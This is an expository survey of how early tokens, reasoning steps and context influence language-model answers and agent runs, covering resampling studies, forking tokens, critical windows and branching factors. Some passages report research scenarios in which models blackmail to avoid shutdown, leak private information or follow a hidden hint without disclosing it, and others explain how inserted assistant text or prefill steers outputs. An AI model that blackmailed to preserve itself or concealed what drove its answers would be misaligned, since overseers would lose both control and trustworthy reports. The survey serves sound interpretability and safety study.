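# How early context shapes long language-model outputs and agent runs, and when to intervene

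## What "early" means in a long model output

A large language model is a program that produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Every new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output, so a difference of one word near the start of an answer can change everything that follows. The same is true when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many rounds by running programs, reading the results and acting again. People who supervise long answers and agent runs have to choose how much checking to do near the beginning and how much near the end. That choice depends on how much the early part determines what follows, and assessing this requires defining "early" clearly and having a way to measure influence.

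### One token at a time

At each point the model takes the preceding text as input and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) writes out the probability of a whole answer with the chain rule. For an answer of n tokens x₁ to xₙ that follows a prompt c:

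P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A token can affect only the tokens after it. The first token can affect all the others because every factor after the first is conditioned on x₁. The formula doesn't guarantee that x₁ matters, since the later probabilities could be the same whatever x₁ was. For most tokens, changing the token leaves the later probabilities nearly the same.

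*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an early word largely determines the answer. Someone asks a model for the current British head of state, and the model begins by stating the year. If it produces "2021", the answer will probably be Queen Elizabeth; if it produces "2024", King Charles. By the time the model reaches the name, the name is close to certain. Anyone who looked only at the probability of the final words would wrongly conclude that the answer had never been uncertain.

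### The context and the agent loop

A model's context is all the text it can read when it produces its next token. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for how its models should behave, divides this text into messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever builds the application, and user messages from the person using it. Assistant messages contain the model's own output, and tool messages contain the output of programs such as a web search. The common term "system prompt" refers to standing instructions from a developer or operator, whichever role the messages containing them have. These instructions usually come at the start of the context.

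Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a message's authority depends on its role. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, and assistant and tool messages have no authority of their own. Order matters only between instructions of equal rank, where the later one replaces the earlier. An instruction therefore gains no authority by coming first, and the summary of the August 2026 revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists no change to this rule. Actual behaviour can differ, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

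An agent runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software combines the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final reply. Each pass through the loop is a step, and the full sequence of reasoning, actions and results is the run's trajectory.

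Each new prompt begins with the whole of the old one, word for word, because the server can reuse its earlier computation only where the beginning of the prompt matches exactly. If the user changes the agent's permissions midway, Codex appends a new developer message and leaves the outdated one in place.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes how tool results, reasoning and user messages build up in the context until they reach the token limit. Codex handles this by compaction, replacing a context that passes a set length with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. ChatGPT truncates a conversation that has grown too long, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. After either operation, the early text may be gone from the context, but any file edits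 the agent made earlier remain.

### Three meanings of "early"

Suppose a developer tells a programming agent never to touch a certain database, and a user then asks it to fix a failing test. At step 3 the agent misreads a log file and settles on the wrong cause. At step 150 it writes its final report, which begins with the word "Fixed".

"Fixed" is early in the answer, but it comes at the end of the run and is almost the last text in the context. The misreading at step 3 is early in the run, but pages of instructions and tool descriptions come before it in the context. The developer's instruction is early in the context and isn't part of any step. Unless compaction removes it, the model still has it as input at step 150, with far more text in between than at step 1.

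Much confusion comes from applying a finding about one of these meanings of "early" to another. An experiment that changes the first five tokens of an answer doesn't measure how long an agent will persist with a mistake from step 3, and neither result shows whether an instruction works better at the top or the bottom of the context. When a model reasons at length before answering, its first token can also be far from the first token of its answer. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a mid-sized reasoning model's responses to ten hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

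### How much of an outcome one step settles

We can call early influence disproportionate only if we can measure it against a total. Probability theory provides such a total for any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as "the final answer is correct" or "the agent deletes the file". Let pₜ be the probability of that outcome given everything up to step t, assuming generation continues as usual. This probability is p₀ before the model has produced anything and 1 or 0 at the end.

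The sequence of these probabilities is a martingale, which means that the average of the next value, over all possible next steps, equals the present value. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove this for the final answers of reasoning models under any fixed way of continuing. If pₜ were 0.7 and the next step would raise it to 0.8 on average, the chance of the outcome would already be 0.8. The result holds even for a model that reasons badly, such as one that regularly abandons correct answers, because pₜ already accounts for that tendency.

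A fixed total follows. Since pₜ₊₁ averages out to pₜ, the expected squared change at one step reduces to a difference of squares:

E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[pₜ₊₁²] − E[pₜ²]

When this is summed over all steps, all terms cancel except the first and last. The final probability is 0 or 1, so its square equals itself and also averages p₀. The expected squared changes therefore sum to p₀ − p₀², or p₀(1 − p₀).

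*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this result to test whether people revise their forecasts rationally. Its example is the probability of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin. The probability starts at 0.25, so the expected total of the squared changes should be 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. The first toss moves the probability to 0.5 or 0, a change of 0.25 either way, which contributes 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the second moves the probability from 0.5 to 1 or 0; if it is tails, the probability stays at 0. The second toss therefore contributes 2/16 on average, twice as much as the first, so coming first doesn't by itself give a toss a larger share.

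For an answer with p₀ = 0.5, the total is 0.25. If the first step moves the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, the change is 0.4 in either direction and its square is 0.16, which is 64% of the total. All later steps, however many there are, share the remaining 36%. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) states the single-step rule behind this: the expected squared change equals the expected fall in p(1 − p). Here p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the expected total for the later steps is 0.09.

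An early stretch is disproportionate if its share of the total exceeds its share of the steps. In a run of 100 steps, an even split would give each step 1%, so a first step with 64% has 64 times an even share.

The measure is an average over many runs, and a single run can swing back and forth far more than the total suggests. A large share of a small total may also be unimportant. If p₀ is 0.99, the total is only 0.0099, so a first step with 64% of it resolves very little uncertainty. The share also depends on which outcome is measured, since the opening of a story may fix its genre but leave the ending wide open. In an agent run, some of the movement comes from tool results, so a step with a large share may not be one where the model made a choice.

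The total excludes the effect of text already in the context before generation starts. A system prompt that makes a refusal nearly certain has its whole effect on p₀, which leaves little uncertainty for the model's own tokens to resolve. Measuring the effect of such a prompt requires comparing p₀ under different prompts.

### Estimating the probability by resampling

Researchers estimate pₜ by resampling, because computing it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation. They keep the text up to step t, have the model generate many continuations from there, and count how often the outcome occurs. Repeating this one step later and subtracting the first estimate from the second gives the estimated change due to that step.

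Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 continuations for each sentence of a reasoning trace, or about 14,400 for a response of 144 sentences. A model asked to replace a sentence often just rewords it, so their main measure counts only replacements with a different meaning. Bigelow and colleagues work with single tokens. At each position in an answer, they try every alternative with a high enough probability under the model, generate a batch of continuations from each, and weight the results by the model's probabilities. They do this to find forking tokens, places where replacing one likely word with another changes the distribution of final answers.

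A method that takes less compute interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, but this measures the chance that an immediate answer is right, which can differ from the chance that the full chain of reasoning ends correct. Zhou and colleagues describe two chains that each have a 50% chance of ending correct, although an immediate answer would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. The martingale rule applies only to the chance of ending correct. Bogdan and colleagues object to forced answers for a similar reason. If a problem needs a calculation that the model always performs late in its reasoning, a forced answer will be wrong at every point before it, and an early sentence that set the whole approach will appear to have had no effect.

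Resampling error inflates the shares of small steps. With 100 continuations and a true probability near 0.5, each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The difference between two estimates has a variance of 0.005, which adds to the squared change even when the true probability hasn't moved. Over 144 sentences with the probability near 0.5, this spurious movement would reach about 0.7, almost three times the true total of 0.25. A real first step worth 0.16 would still stand out, but the many small steps after it would seem to matter much more than they do. Augenblick and Rabin warn that large measurement errors inflate their statistic. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the same statistic to the beliefs of language-model agents, calculates the excess as twice the noise variance per step.

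Resampling is also harder in practice with agents. To resample from step 40, someone has to restore the files and programs to their state at that step, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### Natural and forced influence

All of this describes natural influence, in which the model itself produces the text at its usual frequencies. If a model would produce a given passage with probability q, the chance of the outcome after that passage can be at most p₀/q, since otherwise runs with the passage would by themselves push the overall rate above p₀. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 5% of runs. A passage that appears in half of its runs can raise that figure to 10% at most. A passage that appears in one run out of a thousand could raise it to 100%, but would still account for only about 2% of the harmful answers.

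Influence is forced when someone else inserts the text. The rare passage can then appear in every run, along with the harmful answer. The arithmetic of shares doesn't limit this, because the inserted text no longer comes from the distribution used to compute the average. Bigelow and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that manually setting a word in a story to "coconut" could well change the story's direction, but they study only words the model was likely to generate.

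Developers can easily send a model "assistant" messages that it never generated. OpenAI's technical reference states that messages in this role "are presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". A prefill, which is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn for the model to continue, works the same way.

Text inserted into a model's output can affect the final answer more than text the model wrote itself, but it often affects it less. Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence announcing an error and a wrong result at 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the correct answer. The model was right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could keep reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

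*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in test scenarios where models tend to blackmail someone or expose private information. The researchers inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts changed the outcome little, and the models often ignored or soon overrode them. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled at that point and kept a sentence with the intended meaning that the model had produced itself. For some kinds of sentence, the behaviour then disappeared entirely. An experiment with inserted text can therefore miss influence that the same thought would have had if the model had produced it on its own.

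## Which tokens and sentences decide an answer

Resampling shows where in an answer the probability of the final outcome changes. Researchers have mostly applied it to questions with a checkable answer, many of them in mathematics. The decisive points they found range from the first word to the last line.

### Single tokens that switch the answer

The original experiment, by Bigelow and colleagues, used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model answered each question once, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, the researchers then took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They weighted the results by the candidates' probabilities to get oₜ, the distribution of final answers at position t. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens and cost about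 two dollars.

To find sudden changes, they tracked the distance between oₜ and the distribution at the start. They fitted this distance with a statistical model made of straight lines that could break and restart at another level, and used it to estimate the number and location of the breaks. They counted an answer as having a change point if the odds of at least one break exceeded nine to one.

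One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and the distribution collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to a completely different set of answers. In a physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain for most of the text, until the model wrote the first digit of the result. The model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, although the equation it had just written comes to 8.9.

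Some forks had no visible connection to the answer. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if an opening parenthesis followed the words "weekly consumption", and $504 if the word "by" followed them. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start but had disappeared partway through.

The frequency of change points varied widely by task. They appeared in 63% of answers to a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, 43% of answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and roughly 30% of answers to two sets of math word problems and a set of questions that combine several facts. They appeared in 7% of short stories and in no answers to a simple coin-flip puzzle.

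Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the survival rate, which is the chance that the model finishes an answer without sampling a token that sharply changes the outcome. Average survival rates by task were only 13% to 33%. For a question with two possible answers, their threshold for a sharp change corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points. This is more than three times the sampling error with 30 continuations, so noise alone would seldom produce it. The coin-flip puzzle had a survival rate of 20% even though it had no change points. A series of unlikely alternative tokens can add up to a high risk while the average distribution drifts too slowly to register as a change point.

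The curves in these experiments looked jumpy, as if nearly every token mattered a little, but most of that jumpiness was sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on 100 multiple-choice questions, used two open 8-billion-parameter models to generate 200 continuations per candidate token, and 1,000 for two of the questions, producing a dataset of 1.77 billion tokens. With this many samples, the curves became smooth except at a few forking points, where they still changed abruptly. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling noise would. The large forks were real but so narrow that measuring at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth missed most of them.

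*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, 83% of the chosen points fell within or just after a key reasoning step, often in the middle of an equation. The most common tokens there were variables, digits and operators. The method finds where the model was unsure, but doesn't show that each choice changed the answer.

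### The first token and the length of the reasoning

The first word of a reasoning trace carries almost no information about the problem, so it is a good test of whether position alone can give a token influence. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models trained to reason on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They used 500 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 500 competition problems from MATH-500. Without intervention, the models began at least 92% of their traces with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Traces beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" were much longer.

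The difference in length remained when the researchers forced each of the four openings on every question, so harder questions making "Okay" more likely cannot fully explain it. "Okay" might also lengthen the answer only by leading to a wordier second sentence, which then leads to more of the same. To test this, they took the first 50 to 200 tokens of an existing trace, replaced only the first token, and let the model continue.

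The table gives results on MATH-500 with a 200-token prefix, so 199 unchanged tokens separate the swapped word from the new text. "Before" refers to continuations from the unedited prefix.

| Model | Swap | Remaining tokens, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | long opening → "To" | 3,343 → 1,968 | 78.5% → 76.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | long opening → "To" | 2,796 → 2,278 | 88.6% → 88.2% |
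| Llama, 8 billion | long opening → "To" | 3,101 → 2,368 | 81.4% → 80.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | short opening → "Okay" | 266 → 2,260 | 62.8% → 70.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | short opening → "Okay" | 240 → 1,104 | 71.3% → 79.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion | short opening → "Okay" | 278 → 1,992 | 53.4% → 66.8% |

Replacing a long opening with a short one cut the remaining reasoning by up to two-fifths with little loss of accuracy. The opposite swap made the remaining reasoning four to nine times as long and raised accuracy by 8 to 13 percentage points. On the easier GSM8K problems, accuracy changed little with either swap, although the smallest model's remaining reasoning fell from 1,461 tokens to 419.

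The effect weakened slowly as the prefix grew longer. For that model on GSM8K, changing the opening to "To" cut the remaining length by 83% when the prefix was 50 tokens long, and by 71% when it was 200. The effect was weaker on programming problems, where a short opening cut the remaining reasoning by 5% to 13%.

Liu and colleagues then investigated how a word could affect text so much later. They compared the probabilities for each next token under "First" and under "Okay", with all other text the same. At most positions the probabilities barely differed, and the most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. These positions were more concentrated near the start of the trace but also occurred late in it. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens. When Liu and colleagues blocked attention to the first token only at the sensitive positions,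 the gap in length shrank by 51% to 96%.

In a second intervention, the trace still began with "First", but at the sensitive positions the model drew its next token from the probabilities it would have had after "Okay". Reasoning became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The opening therefore works by influencing a modest number of later choices, and changing those choices directly can override it. All three models learned from the same teacher, so it is unclear how far the finding extends to models trained differently.

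*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) interprets the opening of a trace as a choice of reasoning mode. Traces that open with "Okay," tend to go back and reconsider earlier steps, while those that open with "Let" or "To" tend to proceed without backtracking. The accuracy figures in the table fit this reading, since reconsidering helps on hard problems and is rarely needed on easy ones.

Some early influence comes from the guess a model forms from the question, before it writes anything. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this guess by making models answer immediately, without reasoning. When the guess was further from the conclusion the model later reached by reasoning, the reasoning was 21% to 43% longer. Deleting the question from the context after a model's reasoning first reached an answer shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%. The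 deletion may do more than remove the guess's influence, because it also leaves the model with less to check its answer against.

### A wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, argue that reasoning models fail mainly because they start badly. Their "first step" runs from the beginning of the trace to the first appearance of the word "Alternatively", an average of 1,355 tokens in one of their datasets.

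The researchers generated 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and dropped the problems that a model always or never solved. To judge a first step, they cut the trace off after it and made the model answer. The final answer was correct 40 percentage points less often when this early answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap was 43 points for problems in the hardest third of the difficulty scale and 33 points for those in the easiest third.

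A gap like this can arise even if the first step has no influence on the final answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each of them right on an easy question and a 10% chance on a hard one, and the two are independent within each question. Across both questions, the final answer is right in 82% of the traces with a correct first step and in 18% of those with a wrong one. The entire 64-point gap comes from the difference in difficulty between the questions.

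Splitting the problems by difficulty removes most of this effect. In the hardest group, the success rate on each problem was between 0 and 33%. If the first step made no difference within a problem, the success rates after good and bad first steps would both fall in that range and differ by at most 33 points. They differed by 43, so success must depend on the first step in at least some problems. Traces for the same problem differ only in the random choice of tokens, so the content of the first step makes the difference.

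The size of the influence is less clear. Over all problems, the correlation between a correct first step and a correct final answer was 0.60, which corresponds to 36% of the variance in final correctness. Part of that comes from differences in problem difficulty, which exist before the model writes anything. A stretch of a thousand tokens or more could account for 36% without having a disproportionate influence. Liao and colleagues also observe that the first step resembles the final summary more than later steps do, but an opening that restates the problem would resemble a summary anyway.

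They then altered the first step directly. They took a correct final summary, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and changed the remaining result by 1 or 10, so that in one example 100 plus 13 gives 103. They placed this text at the start of the model's reasoning, followed by "Alternatively". A Qwen-based model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly 94.8% of the time after the unaltered text and 28.5% after the altered text. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

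This shows a causal effect, but the intervention is unusual. The inserted text is a complete worked solution with a false result, so the model starts from a finished wrong answer. After a naturally occurring early mistake, such as a misread condition, the model usually still has to find the solution. The 7-billion-parameter model also seems to have seldom reworked the problem. It wrote only about 950 more tokens after the unaltered text and 1,100 after the altered text, while Qwen3-8B wrote roughly 8,000 in either case.

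For a more natural test, Liao and colleagues built LaBoR, a set of 53 competition problems. Each comes with a faulty first step that a small model had written and that led it to a wrong answer. They kept only mistakes that two models had failed to recover from. Eight open models then tried the problems with and without the faulty step. Seven lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six of the 53 problems. The largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. Even this model solved only 47% of the problems, which limits how far accuracy could fall. Text from another model may also have less influence than a model's own. Still, the losses are much smaller than the 40-point gap in the observational data, even though the selection favoured persistent mistakes.

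### Plans, doubts and calculations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues examined every sentence of a trace and asked what kind of sentence has the most influence. They chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For a sentence S, they compared the final answers when the model kept S with the answers when it wrote something of a different meaning in that place:

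importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The researchers used a second model to turn sentences into vectors, and counted a replacement as different in meaning only if its similarity to the original was below the median.

Another language model sorted the sentences by function. Calculations made up a third of them, but sentences that planned, expressed doubt or backtracked had more influence on the answer. When the researchers instead measured influence by forcing an immediate answer after each sentence, a method they object to, calculations ranked highest.

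A calculation usually follows from a decision the model has already made. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading toward an answer of 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. The dozens of sentences of arithmetic that followed were necessary, but the model was likely to do that arithmetic in some form once it had adopted this method.

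A second model gave a similar ranking on the same ten problems, but the sample is small, and a sentence's function is partly tied to its position. Sentences that set up the problem come about a tenth of the way through on average and had a moderate effect, while self-checks come mostly in the second half and had less. The estimates also become unreliable when few of the replacements differ in meaning.

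Macar and colleagues applied the approach to four reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, in their scenario where a model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. On the measure from the mathematics experiments, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. But when an idea is removed, the model often returns to it a few sentences later, which hides the effect of the removal. The researchers therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea was gone from the whole trace. Planning sentences then looked more important than other kinds. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

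A larger study of mathematics problems only partly confirms the ranking. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) generated ten responses to each of 180 problems with three sizes of the open model Qwen3. They then produced 50 continuations from every paragraph. They counted a paragraph as consequential if it changed the probability of the response's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. In the smallest model, fewer than 2% of paragraphs were consequential, and the share was even lower when the model used its long "thinking" mode.

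In correct responses without thinking, doubts and self-checks were the sentences most likely to be consequential. With thinking, doubts and calculations were the most likely. In wrong responses, the statement of the final answer was the most likely to be consequential in both modes, which suggests that the model often produced its wrong answer at the very end.

The disagreement over calculations may come partly from the measures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence increases whenever probability shifts between answers, even from one wrong answer to another, while Du and colleagues measure only movement towards or away from a single answer. They also compare a paragraph with what the model would normally have written there, including the same idea in other words, so a step the model would almost certainly have taken scores zero even if it is necessary.

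### Position and function

Du and colleagues also tracked the probability of a correct answer through each response. In the smallest model, a correct answer was more likely than not at every paragraph in 24% of responses without thinking and 61% with it. They excluded the longest fifth of the thinking responses, which probably concerned harder problems, so the 61% may be too high. Even so, the model and the prompt had made success likely on many questions before any reasoning began, which left little for any sentence, early or late, to change.

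The eventual wrong answer was likely from the start in only 1% to 3% of wrong responses without thinking and 12% with it. In the thinking model, the probability of that answer climbed gradually in 59% of cases and jumped in a single paragraph in 24%. Without thinking, sudden jumps were somewhat more common than gradual climbs. These figures don't fit well with the view that most failures start with a bad opening, unless "opening" covers the first thousand tokens or more.

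The change points in GPT-3.5's answers weren't tied to the beginning either. In the letter puzzle they often came early. In both sets of mathematical word problems and in the questions combining several facts, most came in the middle, and in the exam questions many came close to the end. Theorists use the term "critical window" for a short stretch in which a feature of the output becomes settled. In these tasks, the window's position depended on when the model had to commit to a fact, a method or a number.

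Sometimes no single sentence decides the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and picked 40 reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, had the model continue, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole trace. Although the hint came before all the reasoning, it affected the answer through many slight biases along the way. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning.

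The 2026 studies by Du, Liu and Bigelow and their colleagues all used open models released in 2024 or 2025. Resampling from the middle of a trace requires placing partial reasoning in the model's own turn, and Liao and colleagues point out that providers of closed models generally don't let outsiders do this. We therefore know less about how the strongest current models behave, although Qwen3-235B showed no loss, which suggests that larger models may recover better from a bad start.

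For the models tested, an early token can have a large effect on how the model reasons and for how long. Whether the answer is right depends more on the points where the model chooses a method, recalls a fact or finds a mistake, which can come anywhere. A sentence's function doesn't reliably identify these points. In one geometry problem from Du and colleagues, the model twice considered whether it had made an error. At step 220, this didn't change the probability of its final answer. At step 305, it found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

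## Why outputs settle: a mathematical account

Resampling studies locate the points where an answer's outcome changes, but they don't explain why a model that could have written many different answers usually has few options left by the end. Ordinary probability explains much of this narrowing.

### Two kinds of answer

Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer to a question, A and B, equally often. Each token it writes is evidence about which kind it is writing. If the first token is three times as likely in A answers as in B answers, the odds of A go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 75%. Each further token that favors A by the same ratio triples the odds again, so the probability reaches 90% after two tokens, 96% after three and 99.6% after five.

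The model needs no explicit opinion about A and B for this to happen. Its next-token probabilities are a weighted average of those for the two kinds:

P(next token | text so far) = w × P_A(next token | text so far) + (1 − w) × P_B(next token | text so far)

Here w is the probability of A given the text so far, which follows from Bayes' rule. As w approaches 1, the second term shrinks toward 0, and the model continues almost as if B answers didn't exist.

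Some tokens in an A answer will favour B. If every position offers one token that favours A three to one and one that favours B three to one, each token in an A answer has a one-in-four chance of favouring B. Averaged over all such sequences, the first token accounts for 25% of the total expected squared change in the probability of A, the second for 15% and the third for about 12%. Early tokens have more influence here because it is still uncertain whether the answer will be A or B.

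This advantage depends on the evidence starting at the first token. If A and B answers share their first hundred words, the odds don't change until the next word. The advantage also depends on each token adding new evidence. Once an answer contains "Queen", the word "Elizabeth" changes the odds very little.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tracked odds of this kind in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. In most of their tests, the model wrote a few lines about whether the sum of four numbers was even and then gave a verdict. At each token, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two verdicts. They counted the preference as settled once it favoured the eventual verdict with at least 88% confidence and never switched afterwards. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. In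 a task that compared two sums, the preference also settled early in eight wrong answers, so settling early does not mean the preference is correct.

Their measure assumes that the verdict comes next, so it has the same weakness as forcing an immediate answer. The model also always took its most probable token, so resampling under that rule would have shown no uncertainty at any point.

### Critical windows

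*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) develops a general theory of critical windows from this kind of reasoning. The theory builds on resampling, which means cutting off the end of an output and having the model write a new ending. If the model rewrites only the last sentence of a story about a cat, the story will still be about a cat. If it rewrites from a point before the cat is first mentioned, the new story may be about a dog.

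The definition compares a group of outputs with a smaller group inside it, such as pet stories and cat stories. It uses the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For a small error ε, the window runs between two points:

- It opens at the last point where the beginnings of cat stories and of pet stories in general are still within ε of each other, while pet stories are already at least 1 − ε² away from all other outputs.
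- It closes at the first point where the beginnings of cat stories are at least 1 − ε² away from all other outputs, including dog stories.

The main theorem describes what happens after a cut. Suppose someone cuts cat stories back to a point where their beginnings look like those of pet stories in general but still differ clearly from everything else. The model's new completions will then be distributed almost like pet stories in general. Their distance from that distribution is at most

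ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the probability of outputs outside the larger group divided by the probability of those inside it. If pet stories make up half of all outputs and ε is 0.05, the bound is about 0.085. If they make up 1%, W is 99 and the bound exceeds 1, which rules nothing out. For rare behaviour, the theorem is informative only when ε is far smaller.

The theorem assumes only that the outputs form a mixture of kinds with fixed weights and that shortening a text never adds information. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proved a similar result for diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. That proof required every kind of output to have a distribution with a particular single-peaked shape, which the newer theorem doesn't need. However, the newer theorem doesn't guarantee that a window exists, because the two conditions for one may never hold at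 the same point.

The prediction that windows are narrow comes from worked examples. One example models solving a mathematics problem as a series of steps forward or backward. A strong solver steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The number of steps needed to tell them apart is proportional to 1/Δ² and doesn't depend on the length of the solution. The three-to-one tokens above correspond to a Δ of 0.25, and halving Δ would make the window about four times as long.

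This window comes at the start because the two solvers differ from their first step, but the theory doesn't require a window to be early. In another example, two kinds of output are the same up to some later token and then quickly diverge. Li and colleagues apply the theory to a demonstration by Anthropic in which its model Claude stopped coding and began browsing pictures of Yellowstone National Park. The window there is the moment when Claude first turned to the pictures, however late in the run that was.

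Their first test on a language model used five sentences, each with a choice between two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They cut off an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers at different points and generated 10,000 completions. The chance that a completion repeated the original choices jumped exactly where each chosen word appeared. The prompt let almost nothing else vary, so the result confirms the arithmetic more than it tests the theory.

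For a harder test, the researchers used 400 questions from each of seven reasoning benchmarks. They cut three small models' answers at various fractions of their length and generated 100 completions from each cut. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, windows appeared in a minority of each model's answers (42.2% for Llama, 30.2% for Phi-3 and 16.6% for Qwen2.5).

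Answers with a window were less accurate for every model and benchmark, by 3 to 73 percentage points. The researchers link the windows to mistakes in reasoning, but the definition of a window produces part of the gap. The original answer's probability can rise by more than 50 points only if it starts below 50%, which is rare for the correct answer to an easy question.

### The branching factor

Critical windows concern one feature of an output at a time. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use a broader measure, the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens. It starts from the entropy of the next token, H = −Σ p ln p, where the sum covers the probabilities p of all candidate tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as probability spreads over more tokens. For N tokens, the branching factor is the exponential of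 the average entropy:

B = exp[(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N]

A choice among four equally likely tokens gives a branching factor of 4, while a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% gives about 1.4.

Yang and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. They sampled 50 answers per prompt, mainly from Llama models, on tasks including exam questions, news articles and stories. The branching factor of base models was usually two to five times that of aligned models. The gap was sometimes larger near the start of the answer, at about 12 for base models and 1.2 for aligned models. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 60 billion plausible openings and the aligned model about six. The factor usually fell as the answer went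 on in both types of model.

When there are few plausible alternatives, the sampling method should matter less. Switching from conservative to looser sampling settings reduced a 70-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on science questions by 19%, but reduced its aligned version's accuracy by only 3%. The difference was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, with reductions of 31% for the base version and 20% for the aligned one.

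A single average can't show when the narrowing happened. A model that chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of two steps has an average branching factor of 2. So does a model that chooses among four equally likely tokens and then has only one option, although its output is settled after the first token. The researchers found the downward trend by computing the factor separately for successive blocks of five tokens.

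A falling branching factor is also different from a settled outcome. Resolving an even choice between A and B removes one bit of uncertainty in total, however long the text is, while a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 3.6 bits per token. A large, lasting decline must therefore involve many choices or have some other cause, such as repetitive text. An answer with a branching factor near 1 almost throughout can still contain one open choice that decides the result.

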